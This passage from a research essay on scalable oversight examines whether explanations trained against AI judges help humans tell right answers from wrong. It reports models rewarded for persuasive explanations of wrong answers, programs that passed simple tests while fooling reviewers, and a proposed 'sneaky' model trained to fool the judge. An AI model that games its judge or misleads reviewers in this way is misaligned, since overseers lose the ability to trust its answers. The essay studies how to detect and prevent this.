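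Self-Proving Models, by Amit and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their work on interactive proofs, uses a handwritten verifier that checks every answer by querying the trained model. The verifier has to be sound against every possible prover, so a model can't learn to exploit it. This requires a problem for which someone can write down a complete check, such as multiplying two matrices. A learned verifier works on a wider range of problems, but its developers can only report how it did against the attacks they tried.

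### AI judges in place of people

All of these methods train against an AI reader, mainly because human judgments are expensive. Wen and colleagues used 8,525 training questions in their reading task and paid reviewers up to $3 per judgment. At that rate, collecting p₀ and p for one explanation of each question would cost about $50,000, and reinforcement learning needs many explanations per question. The practical value of these methods depends on whether an explanation that helps an AI judge tell right from wrong does the same for a person.

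Off-the-shelf AI judges would be a poor source of reward. Plausible explanations made the 14 models that Cai and colleagues tested in October 2026 more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in their average d′. The rate at which they rejected wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when shown one. A model trained to win such judges' approval would be rewarded for writing plausible explanations for its answers, whether or not they were right.

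Choosing judges that know the subject doesn't solve this. The judges answered 93.2% of the easy questions mentioned earlier correctly on their own, but persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On a separate set of image questions, a plain explanation lowered rejection of wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%, and pointing to the evidence by drawing a red box around the object that the wrong answer named lowered it further, to 50.3%.

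Changing the instructions helps some judges reject wrong answers. Cai and colleagues told ten judge models to be conservative, which raised rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average compared with giving them persuasive explanations alone. Telling the models to solve the problem first raised rejection by 13%. But the effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a loss of 1 point for another, so developers would have to test each judge separately.

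These results suggest that AI judges are good stand-ins for people in one respect, since ordinary explanations also shift people's criterion in the same direction and do little to raise their d′. But an AI judge can match people on average and still be fooled by different explanations. Debate has also affected the two differently, making human judges more accurate and at least one AI judge less accurate. If a phrase persuades the AI judge but not people, or the reverse, a model trained against the judge will find that difference.

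Agreement between a reward and human judgment before training is therefore weak evidence that the reward will work well in training. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and checked that this reward resembled human judgment. Its correlation with reviewers' ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one reviewer and another, and higher than the 0.49 between ratings and actual correctness. Training on it still produced programs that passed simple tests and fooled people, because the reward failed to penalize the same kinds of errors that reviewers missed.

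A judge used for training has to share people's limits without being as easily fooled. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier was weak at math, but it learned from labeled right and wrong solutions, including new deceptions in each round. This probably made it more useful than an untrained judge like the one Cai and colleagues tested. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' listener was weak because it couldn't see the answer. In both cases, people's judgments improved along with the AI reader's, which is the best evidence so far that the benefits of training with an AI judge can carry over to people. But the tasks were limited to trivia questions and grade-school math under time pressure.

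### Testing transfer on hard tasks

An experiment on transfer should begin with problems that reviewers can't solve and whose answers someone else can establish, such as advanced math with computer-checked proofs or difficult programs with thorough hidden tests. A strong solver answers them, and its answers are then frozen. Several copies of one model learn to explain the same answers under different rewards:

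- no further training
- approval from an AI judge
- the discrimination reward, with an AI judge supplying p₀ and p
- the prover-verifier game, with a separate translator

People who were not involved in the training then judge a balanced set of right and wrong answers, each with an explanation from one of these models. Another group sees only the answer and the solver's stated confidence. Everyone has enough time to read and sees each problem only once. The explanations come from early and late in training and appear in random order, which avoids the flaw in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot. Participants estimate how likely each answer is to be right and are paid under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest estimates. When they reject an answer, they mark the faulty step.

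By the earlier formula, detecting a gain of 0.3 in d′ would take about 5,800 judgments across the five groups, or 11,600 to allow for similarity among each person's judgments. Kirchner and colleagues collected more than that, but harder problems would take longer and need better-paid reviewers. Comparing several stages of training would require more judgments.

The most revealing result would be a graph of d′ during training, with one line for the AI judge and one for people. If both lines rise together, the judge is a fair substitute for people. If the judge's line keeps rising while the human line levels off or falls, the model has begun to tailor its explanations to the judge, and training should have stopped when the lines diverged.

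Two additions would bring the test closer to real oversight. First, reviewers could judge explanations from a sneaky model trained to fool the AI judge, to measure how many of its tricks also work on people. Second, the test could cover a field left out of training. For example, a model could train on math and code, then explain answers about law or medicine, using questions for which the experimenters have labels that were never used in training. Overseers will mostly need help where there are no labels to train on, so a gain that appears only in math and code would help them little.
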